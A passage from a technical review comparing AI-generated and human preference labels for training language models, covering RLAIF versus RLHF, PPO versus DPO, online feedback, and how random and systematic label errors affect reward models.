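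That calculation covers only chance in the ratings. Two training runs can also differ, and another experiment in the same paper suggests by how much. Lee and colleagues trained one summary policy on labels from their standard prompt, which agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time, and another on labels from a two-sentence prompt, which agreed 76.1 percent of the time. Evaluators preferred the standard-prompt policy 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after length correction. That gap is larger than the one between the policies trained on human and AI labels. The prompt may explain it, or two runs of the same recipe may differ this much by chance, and one pair of runs isn't enough to tell which. If the prompt does explain it, human labels would probably have beaten AI labels had the main comparison used the two-sentence prompt.

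How the researchers chose a version of each policy may also have narrowed the gap a little. For each policy, they took four high-scoring versions from different points in training, had a language model judge their answers against the SFT model's, read about a dozen answers themselves, and kept the best version. This gave an AI judge some influence over the policy trained on human labels too.

Two policies that win equally often can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as an author's age that the post never gave. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, but a sample that small would reveal only a large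 difference.

The tasks were also narrow. A forum summary is a few dozen words long, and a person can check it against the post in a minute. None of the tasks required long answers, specialist knowledge or working code. The labeller and the policy came from the same model family, so the labels may have suited PaLM 2 policies better than others. Lee and colleagues didn't try DPO. On general instructions, human evaluators in the 2023 AlpacaFarm experiments rated models trained on human labels above those trained on AI labels.

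### The harmlessness result

On harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels did better than the one trained on human labels. Evaluators judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many pairs of answers were equally safe. They marked 88 percent of the AI-label policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-label policy and 64 percent for the SFT model. Correcting for length widened the gap between the AI-label and human-label policies slightly, to 91 against 78 percent, and the difference between them was statistically significant.

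This is the most striking number in the paper, but it measures only harmlessness, and an assistant also needs to be helpful. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. Such an assistant would get a perfect score on this evaluation. The AI labeller was asked only which of two answers was more harmful, so its labels did not reward the policy for staying helpful. Constitutional AI, by contrast, trained for and measured both qualities.

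The quality of the human labels may also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's harm labels seem to have been the hardest of the three sets to learn from. Reward models trained on the human labels predicted 72.1 percent of unseen human choices for harmlessness, compared with 76.0 percent for helpfulness and 79.3 percent for summaries. If crowdworkers judged harm inconsistently, or if they rewarded evasive answers as Bai and colleagues suspect, an AI labeller that consistently applied one short instruction could produce better training data.

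### Reward models that predict people less well

Before any reinforcement learning took place, the AI labels looked worse. Lee and colleagues checked each reward model against human choices it hadn't seen.

| Reward model trained on | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

On helpful dialogue, the AI-label reward model scored 8 points lower on the test than the human-label one, but evaluators preferred its policy 52 percent of the time. The test probably favours the human-label models, because the same people labelled the training and test pairs. A reward model can score higher by learning those people's habits, which may not appeal to the different people who evaluated the finished policies.

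The two-prompt experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. The reward model from the short prompt matched human choices 77.9 percent of the time, against 74.2 percent for the standard prompt, but its policy lost to the standard prompt's policy. The labels' agreement rate ranked the two policies correctly and the reward models' accuracy did not, though with only two policies, either result could be luck. Lee and colleagues conclude that judging a reward model's usefulness requires training a policy and having people evaluate it.

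### Smaller labellers

Lee and colleagues also tested AI labellers of three sizes on pairs of summaries. They measured how often each labeller agreed with people, and how often it chose the same position, first or second, after the two summaries were swapped.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
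| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

The AI labeller's 78.0 percent agreement with human annotators is slightly above an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of the pairs in this dataset. The comparison favours the labeller, because it was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Common ways of improving the labels mostly didn't help. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Averaging over 16 randomly varied explanations also lowered it, to between 72.8 and 76.2 percent, depending on how much the explanations varied.

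Judged by agreement, PaLM 2 XS looks like a poor labeller. Its choice depended on the order of the summaries for more than half of the pairs. The researchers used it anyway, to see whether a policy could improve with feedback from a model of its own size. People preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 L. The difference had a p-value of 0.07. After length correction, both figures were 59 percent.

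A likely reason is that the labels were averaged over both orders. If the labeller favoured a response only because of its position, the averaged label is near one half, and the reward model learns almost nothing from it. The reward model therefore learned mostly from pairs on which the labeller had a real preference. Agreement could still matter, because the SFT model had left plenty of room for improvement and a rough signal may have been enough for the easier gains.

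### Scoring answers without a reward model

The reward model in ordinary RLAIF is a smaller copy of the labeller's preferences, and it goes out of date. It learns from answers that older policies wrote, and as training continues the current policy's answers look less and less like them. Lee and colleagues tried removing it. In their direct-RLAIF, the language model itself scores each new answer during reinforcement learning. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the reward depends on the probability of every possible score:

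$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives a 7 a probability of 0.5, an 8 0.3 and a 6 0.2. The score is the weighted average, 7.1, which the researchers rescale to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging separates answers that would otherwise all have received a 7.

The experiments used PaLM 2 XS as the scoring model to save compute, because the scoring model has to read every answer the policy writes. On summaries, people preferred the direct-RLAIF policy to the SFT model 74 percent of the time. They preferred it to the policy whose reward model was trained on PaLM 2 XS labels 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after length correction. On helpful dialogue, they preferred it to the SFT model 66 percent of the time. In the dialogue experiment, the policy started as an exact copy of the scoring model, so it improved with the wording of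 the prompt as the only outside source of preferences.

Lee and colleagues credit the gain on summaries to rewards that stay current as the model trains, and to skipping the reward model, which copies the AI labeller's preferences imperfectly. But direct-RLAIF also asks the labeller for ratings, while ordinary RLAIF asks for comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats often favour different answers, so some of the gain could come from using ratings rather than from removing the reward model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) builds on the same setup, using a language model's scores as the reward but replacing reinforcement learning with a simpler training procedure.

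### Adding AI labels to human ones

A reward model trained on both human and AI labels might beat one trained on either alone if the two kinds of labels contain different errors. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries and found no benefit. The policy trained with both kinds of labels beat the SFT model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the policy trained with human labels alone, and it beat the human-label policy 48 percent of the time. Neither difference was significant. They suggest other approaches they didn't try, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then on human labels for the improved policy's answers.

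Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that plain mixing shouldn't be expected to work. If an AI labeller has a consistent bias, a small share of human labels in the pool only dilutes it. They use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. For a small set of pairs they obtain both a human label $z$ and an AI label $\hat z$, and they train the policy on

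$$L = L_{\text{AI}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The first term is the usual DPO loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs. In the second, $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on one of the $n$ pairs labelled by both a person and the AI, and the bracket is zero wherever the two agree. If the AI labeller favours long answers, the disagreements are mostly on pairs where the person chose the shorter one, and the second term cancels the first term's reward for length. The weights $w_i$ adjust for the two sets in case different models wrote their answers.

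In tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogue, the corrected training beat training on plain mixtures of human and AI labels and came close to a policy trained entirely on human labels. The method treats human labels as correct, so it would also reproduce the annotators' faults. The tests used DPO-style training, so they don't show how the correction would affect a reward model.

Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. After correction for length, neither the human-label policy nor the AI-label policy improved meaningfully on the SFT model. Since human labels produced no meaningful gain, this result doesn't count for or against AI labels. It does mean that the near-equal results in the main table come from datasets on which RLHF was already known to work.

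### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the whole design, in which people and a current model label the same pairs, each set of labels is used for its own reward model and reinforcement learning, and human evaluators judge the results. Recent overviews still rely on Lee and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite them for the view that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more cautiously that it can be competitive in some settings. *Direct Advantage Regression* overstates Lee and colleagues' result by reporting that people preferred the RLAIF models, which is true of the harmless rates but not of summaries, where the policies tied.

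*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, comes closest to a replication. It used the same summary task and HH-RLHF, with the newer GPT-4o as labeller, but it trained the policies with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of people to evaluate them.

| Win rate against SFT | Summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels | 59.2% | 49.2% |
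| Human labels | 60.2% | 55.7% |

The summarization result is similar to that of Lee and colleagues, with only one point between AI and human labels. On dialogue, training on human labels improved on the SFT model, but training on GPT-4o's labels did not. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 74.7 percent of the dialogue pairs, which is not unusually low for this field.

Several factors might explain the difference from Lee and colleagues. DPO may suffer more from labelling errors than a method with a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues also deliberately didn't fine-tune their labelling prompt, because a company that trains models for customers often can't see the customers' data. The human labels may also have been cleaner. Xu and colleagues' best reward models matched held-out human choices on HH-RLHF about 92 percent of the time, far above the 72 to 76 percent that Lee and colleagues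 reached with human labels on Anthropic's data. Labels that predictable probably contain less noise, which would give human feedback a larger advantage. Whatever the cause, a newer and stronger AI labeller doesn't guarantee parity with human feedback on dialogue.

The human labels in HH-RLHF may be a weak baseline. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced them with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It trained the policies with IPO, a relative of DPO. In a small human evaluation with four annotators and 250 comparisons, the policy trained on the probe's labels beat one trained on 50,000 original labels 76.2 percent of the time. The probe isn't the kind of AI judge Lee and colleagues used. But if a small classifier's labels can train a much better policy than the original labels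 do, matching the originals on dialogue is weak evidence of how AI labels would compare with careful human ones.

Careful human curation still seems to improve reward models more than AI curation alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built openly available reward models, compared ways of cleaning up a large pool of preference pairs. Human curation raised the reward model's benchmark score by 2.3 points, while curation by a language model alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language model similar pairs that people had already checked improved its labels, adding 0.9 points. However, the two-prompt experiment showed that a better reward model score doesn't guarantee a better policy.

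Clean comparisons are also harder to find now because a project can collect no preference labels of its own and instead use an existing reward model trained on both human and AI judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pre-training, includes an RLHF stage for answers that no program can check. That stage uses an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model and prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The developers used the dataset's original human labels only to analyse it.

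## Do PPO, DPO and other methods keep their order when the source changes?

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether training methods keep their order when AI labels replace human ones. They built a low-cost AI simulation of a crowd of annotators, trained models on its labels with a range of methods and on human labels with some of the same methods, and compared the two rankings.

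### A simulated crowd

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. People and the simulator labelled these pairs, so the prompts and answers came from the same source in both arms of the experiment.

The human labels cost about $3,000 and came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers picked the 16 of 34 applicants whose choices agreed best with their own, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

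Dubois and colleagues produced the AI labels with 13 simulated annotators, of which five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used DaVinci-003. Their prompts differed in wording and worked examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked for a preference for long or short answers. To make the labels as inconsistent as those of a real crowd, the researchers then replaced half of them with coin flips, which reversed about 25 percent of all labels. Before the coin flips, the simulated crowd agreed with the majority of three people on 65 percent of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66 percent.

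Each trained model answered 805 new instructions, and an evaluator compared its answers with DaVinci-003's. The evaluators were people for the models trained on human labels, and the simulated crowd, without the coin flips, for the models trained on simulated labels.

| Method | Win rate, AI labels and AI evaluator | Win rate, human labels and human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
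| DPO | 46.8% | not trained |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (SFT on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on all 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark (repeated training on high-scoring answers) | 35.6% | not trained |
| Reward conditioning (training with "good" and "bad" tags) | 32.4% | not trained |

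### How much the rank correlation proves

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the 0.98 includes models they didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. For those models, only the evaluator changes between the columns, and any reasonable evaluator will put GPT-4 above a model that can't follow instructions.

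Without them the correlation is 0.94, based on six models. Two of the six are SFT models that use no preference labels, and they are the only two that change places. The other four methods (PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and SFT on preferred answers) learn from preferences, and their order is the same in both columns. Two random orderings of four items would match one time in 24, so this is some evidence, though limited, that methods keep their order.

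The experiment also had little chance of finding a method that does poorly on AI labels but well on human ones. Quark and reward conditioning did badly during development, so the researchers never trained them on human labels.

The most important gap is that nobody trained DPO on the human labels, so *AlpacaFarm* doesn't show whether PPO and DPO keep their order when the labels change. On the simulated labels, DPO tied with PPO even though a quarter of the labels were reversed, whereas Xiao and colleagues expected noisy labels to hurt DPO more than RLHF.

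Even where methods kept their ranking, their best settings changed with the source of the labels. The KL coefficient that worked best for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the two reward models gave scores on different scales. A team that develops its method on AI labels should expect to tune it again on human labels.

### What people thought of the AI-trained models

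In the main comparison, the evaluator changes along with the labels, so we can't tell from it whether people would like the models trained on AI labels. Dubois and colleagues tested this separately for PPO, using human evaluators throughout. They also included a policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without randomly flipping any of them.

| Labels used for PPO | Win rate with human evaluators |
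|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated crowd with 25 percent of labels reversed | 43% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |

The simulated crowd correctly ranked PPO as the best method, but people rated the PPO policy trained on its labels no better than the SFT model. The AI evaluator had measured a ten-point gain, so without the human check, a researcher would have reported a clear improvement.

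The single GPT-4 labeller did much better. Its policy gained six points over the SFT model, a little over half of the eleven points gained with human labels. This is some of the more direct evidence that AI feedback works less well than human feedback on general instructions, though it isn't conclusive. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, so the gap between 55 percent with human labels and 50 percent with GPT-4 labels is just about large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The evaluators also seem to have come from the same small pool of workers who provided the training labels, which would help the policy trained on human labels.

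Some of the gain in every row probably comes from longer answers. People preferred the longer answer in 62 percent of pairs and the simulated crowd did in 64 percent, and selecting the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. People also preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy to ChatGPT, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a separate test with an AI evaluator and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89 percent of comparisons with DaVinci-003 and the PPO policy won 44 percent.

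### Why the noisy labels led to overoptimization

With human labels, the win rate rose as the policy earned higher scores from the reward model, then fell while the scores kept rising. PPO's best results came after 40 to 80 steps, although training ran for 390. The simulated crowd's labels produced the same rise and fall, but with the single GPT-4 labeller, the win rate didn't fall.

Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, so it gives some poor answers a high score. Whether this matters depends on how hard a method searches for high scores. Best-of-n sampling, for example, generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 200 (an invented figure), a sample of four answers will include an overrated one about 2 percent of the time, while a sample of 1,024 will include one 99 percent of the time, and best-of-n may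 then choose it. PPO searches differently but has the same problem.

The GPT-4 labeller ran with its randomness turned off, which made its labels far more consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others, and found rates of 10 percent for GPT-4, 26 percent for the simulated crowd without coin flips, 35 percent for people, and 43 percent for the crowd with coin flips. A reward model can learn a consistent labeller's preferences more accurately from the same 10,000 pairs, which leaves fewer overrated answers for training to find.

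A further test with best-of-n sampling separated the effect of randomly reversing labels from the effect of using varied annotators. GPT-4's labels produced overoptimization when some were randomly reversed, while labels from the 13 annotators without reversals didn't. The researchers tried reversing 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of the labels and settled on 25 because it was the smallest share that produced overoptimization. The simulator therefore reproduces overoptimization by design. The test shows that random errors are enough to cause overoptimization, but human labels also contain errors that many annotators share, and those may contribute too.

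The win-rate curve does not establish that a policy can train on consistent GPT-4 labels indefinitely, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rate may therefore partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4's own preferences. People judged only one policy trained on these labels, after 30 steps.

The choice of labeller also changed the ranking of methods. Best-of-1,024 sampling far outperformed PPO when GPT-4 was both labeller and evaluator, but PPO won when humans did both jobs. The noisy simulator was more reliable for comparing methods, although training on the consistent GPT-4 labels produced a better model. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance, so a team may want one set of AI labels for comparing methods and another for training the model it will release.

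### PPO against DPO on five datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the comparison that *AlpacaFarm* lacks. They used both methods to train Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Meta's Llama 2, on the same datasets, whose labels came from people, language models and votes on a website. They evaluated the results with 11 benchmarks and no human judges, then averaged the scores for six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

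| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors to the site | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, though the two practically tied on HH-RLHF. Its average lead was 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. The lead averaged 0.65 points on the two datasets with direct human preferences and 0.75 on the two with AI preferences. This is the best available evidence that the order of PPO and DPO doesn't depend on who supplied the labels, but it is indirect because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

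The choice of data mattered much more than the method. The best and worst datasets were more than six points apart with either method, and all five datasets ranked in the same order under both.

PPO's small overall lead is also an average of larger differences that partly cancel. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO was ahead by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3; the two were almost level on the other four datasets. A team that cares mainly about truthfulness could reasonably choose DPO on these results, and DPO also needs much less compute.

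PPO has more parts than DPO that a team can improve or get wrong. On UltraFeedback, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics. On a newer starting model, Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. (A sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead, but the results table shows the reverse.) When the researchers used the larger reward model on Llama 3 and added mathematics and coding prompts meant to improve results in those subjects, PPO fell to 58.9, well below DPO.

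### Separating the labeller from the prompts and answers

Ivison and colleagues also trained DPO on 14 datasets in all, and AI feedback seems to win easily. UltraFeedback scored 61.0 and the best human-labelled set, HH-RLHF at its full size of about 158,500 pairs, scored 58.1. The SFT model scored 56.8. But these numbers compare whole datasets, and the labeller is only one part of a dataset. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) writes the parts out. In slightly simplified form, the probability of drawing a particular prompt and two answers, with the first one labelled as better, is

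$$P(x, y_1, y_2, y_1 \succ y_2) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_2\mid x)\;p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the model that writes the answers, and $p$ is the probability that the labeller prefers the first of two answers. A fair test of the labeller changes only $p$, but replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback changes all three.

"Human feedback" can be a misleading category, because datasets labeled by people can have opposite effects on safety. DPO on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and the 2024 data cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Their safety benchmarks also count failures to refuse dangerous requests, so a dislike of refusals could have lowered the scores too. But the crowdworkers' labels in HH-RLHF raised the score to 93.1, which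 is much closer to the 91.9 from UltraFeedback's AI labels than to either Arena score.

The closest comparison of the labellers alone uses the two public datasets from *AlpacaFarm*. DPO scored 56.2 with the human labels and 56.9 with the GPT-4 labels, but the GPT-4 set has 19,465 pairs and the human set 9,686, so the extra data could account for the difference. Both scores are close to the SFT model's 56.8, which makes this a weak test of either labeller. The scores probably changed little because the answers came from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a smaller and older model than Tülu 2 13B. A stronger model may learn little from labels that pick the better of two poor answers, whether they come from humans or GPT-4.

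A difference of 0.7 points can also arise when the labeller stays the same. UltraFeedback contains an overall score from GPT-4 for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. DPO reached 60.3 when Ivison and colleagues chose the preferred answers by overall score, and 61.0 when they used the average of the separate scores.

Size explains part of UltraFeedback's lead. HelpSteer, a human-labelled set with only 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0. Ivison and colleagues made three UltraFeedback subsets of 10,000 pairs each, with answers from strong, middling or weak models, which scored between 57.3 and 58.1. So GPT-4's labels had no visible advantage over HelpSteer's human ones when the sets were about the same size. Size can't explain the lead over HH-RLHF, since UltraFeedback was still 3.2 points ahead when the two sets were equally large. Some of that lead could come from UltraFeedback's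 wider range of prompts. When the researchers trained on one source of UltraFeedback prompts at a time, five of the six sources gave the best result in at least one category.

Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference, and they concluded that GPT-4's choices matter more. They didn't test that conclusion, because GPT-4 labelled all three subsets. A test would have to change the labeller and keep the answers the same. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), by contrast, found that the quality of the preferred answers affects DPO's results most, and the quality of the rejected ones matters less. A strong AI labeller and strong answers usually come in the same dataset, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other when comparing datasets.

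### Old answers and fresh ones

Standard DPO is offline, so all the answers and labels exist before training begins. Another model often wrote the answers. Even if the policy wrote them, it changes during training, so they gradually stop resembling what it would write. PPO avoids part of this problem by training on new answers, but the reward model that scores them still goes out of date.

DPO's loss makes old answers a bigger problem, because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. The loss improves even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may have no labels in an offline dataset. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes this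 weakness and uses DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training.

The same preference dataset can have opposite effects on different starting models. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports DPO experiments on pairs in which people had written both answers. When the model had first gone through SFT on human answers, DPO made its answers less like human ones in all four settings. Without that SFT, DPO made them more like human ones in three of the four. The experiments measured resemblance to human writing, not quality.

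Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, kept DPO's simple loss but replaced the fixed dataset. At each step the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, an AI labeller picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. The procedure then repeats with the updated policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss, which in the notation used for DPO above is

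$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{online}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_{\theta^-}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The only change is that the answers come from the current policy, $\pi_{\theta^-}$. The minus sign means that the calculation treats the two sampled answers as fixed when it updates $\theta$. People could in principle provide the labels, but they would have to do so continuously while the model trains, which Guo and colleagues regard as too expensive. Cheap AI labels therefore make this way of training practical.

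They used the same tasks as Lee and colleagues, with PaLM 2 XS as the policy and PaLM 2 L as the labeller. They also tried IPO and SLiC, two methods related to DPO that use the same kind of pairs with different loss functions. Three people rated each set of answers.

| Task and method | Online version better | Tie | Offline version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
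| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The samples were probably small. The figures in the first row, for example, match counts of 58, 26 and 7 out of 91. But the leads are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Offline DPO's win rate on summaries dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, but the researchers chose the best version of each policy before asking people to judge, so training for too long doesn't explain why the offline versions lost.

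The offline methods learned from human labels on old answers, while the online methods learned from AI labels on new ones. The table alone could therefore mean either that new answers help or that PaLM 2 L labels better than the people did.

In a four-way comparison of summaries, people picked online DPO's as the best 58 percent of the time, offline DPO's 7 percent, RLHF's 6 percent and RLAIF's 3 percent, with ties in the remaining cases. RLAIF also learned from AI labels and came last, so the use of an AI labeller can't explain online DPO's lead. RLHF and RLAIF differ in their labels but finished close together. Online DPO most likely did better because it received labels on its own current answers, while the other methods relied on labels for older ones, either directly or through a reward model.

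Answer length may still explain part of the advantage, because the labeller's preferences affect the policy throughout training. When Guo and colleagues told the labeller to prefer short answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40, and the policy still beat the SFT model. Changing the instructions required no new human data or reward model.

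### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

PPO's lead over DPO doesn't appear in every later experiment. *Direct Advantage Regression* compared several methods on Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using AI feedback from the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The table gives win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4-Turbo and averaged over three training runs. RLOO is a simpler alternative to PPO that needs no value network because it compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

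| Method and feedback | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| Online DPO, AI comparisons | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| RLOO, AI scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| PPO, AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, which supports Guo and colleagues' finding with a different model family. But the comparison is again between fresh AI labels and old human ones. Online training also didn't help in every case. Online IPO reached 79.7 percent on helpful dialogue, slightly less than offline DPO.

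PPO did worse than online DPO on every task, whereas Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did better than offline DPO. This result probably has more to do with how the researchers set up PPO than with the source of the feedback, because RLOO did well with the same AI scores. The researchers tuned PPO only on helpful dialogue and found it very sensitive to its settings. Their value network shared its parameters with the policy, and they suggested that a separate one might help. Dubois and colleagues had found that PPO earned much higher reward when its value network started as a copy of the reward model. PPO implementations can therefore differ considerably in quality between papers, so a ranking of methods partly reflects how well each team implemented them.

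The AI evaluator adds another uncertainty. Online DPO's helpful answers averaged 654 characters and offline DPO's 275, so a preference for longer answers could explain much of the gap. On summaries, the paper's own method won 98.3 percent of comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on that task, human evaluators preferred a trained policy to the SFT model at most 74 percent of the time. The models differ, but a 98 percent win rate is reason to suspect that the AI labeller and the AI evaluator share some preferences.

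The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, on a Polish model, also states that PPO with a trained reward model did not improve on the developers' DPO approach. That is one team's experience with one reward model, but many teams face the same choice and have little reason to keep a method that takes more compute without improving results.

None of these experiments trains both PPO and DPO on human and AI labels for the same pairs and then asks people to judge all four policies. *AlpacaFarm* lacked only the DPO runs and some of the human evaluations. Until someone runs the full comparison, a team can rely on the AI-label ranking when the differences are large, such as PPO's lead over SFT on preferred answers. A one-point difference between PPO and DPO is too small to be confident that it would hold with human labels.

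In 2023, the choice was between a fixed set of human labels and a fixed set of AI labels. Newer work on online feedback collects more than a preference between two answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write plans for research experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, acts as the expert and writes a detailed report along with a score. Training directly on Opus's scores serves as the upper limit, but the paper considers that too demanding for ordinary use, so a copy of Haiku does the routine scoring and receives Opus's written comments on a limited number of samples. All the feedback comes from AI models, so the experiment has no human-label result for comparison.

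## Why do random and systematic label errors have different effects?

A policy can still learn to prefer the right answers when an AI labeller gets a quarter of its labels wrong, as long as the errors are random. If the errors favour one kind of answer, a smaller number of them can reverse the policy's learned preference. The difference comes from how reward models and DPO turn labels into scores.

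Suppose labellers compare the same two answers $n$ times and choose $y_1$ in $k$ of those comparisons. For both a reward model and DPO, the loss on these labels is

$$-\,k\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(n-k)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=k/n$, so training aims for a gap of $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats $k$ as a binomial count, which means that each label favours $y_1$ with a fixed probability $q$. As $n$ grows, $k/n$ settles at $q$, and the gap settles at the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With enough labels, then, an error matters only through its effect on $q$.

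Most datasets have one label per pair, so training averages labels across similar pairs. Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text. Training it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If one feature tracks length, every pair of unequal length affects that feature's weight.

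### Random flips

Let $p$ be the probability that an error-free labeller chooses the better answer, and suppose that a random error then reverses the label at rate $e$. The better answer wins if the labeller chose it and no flip occurred, or if the labeller chose the other answer and a flip did occur:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q-\tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

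The better answer's lead shrinks to $1-2e$ times its original size, but that answer stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. The table shows the effect for a pair with $p = 0.80$.

| Flip rate | Observed preference | Implied reward gap | Labels needed, compared with clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | at least 1.6 times |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | at least 4 times |
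| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | at least 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | no number is enough |

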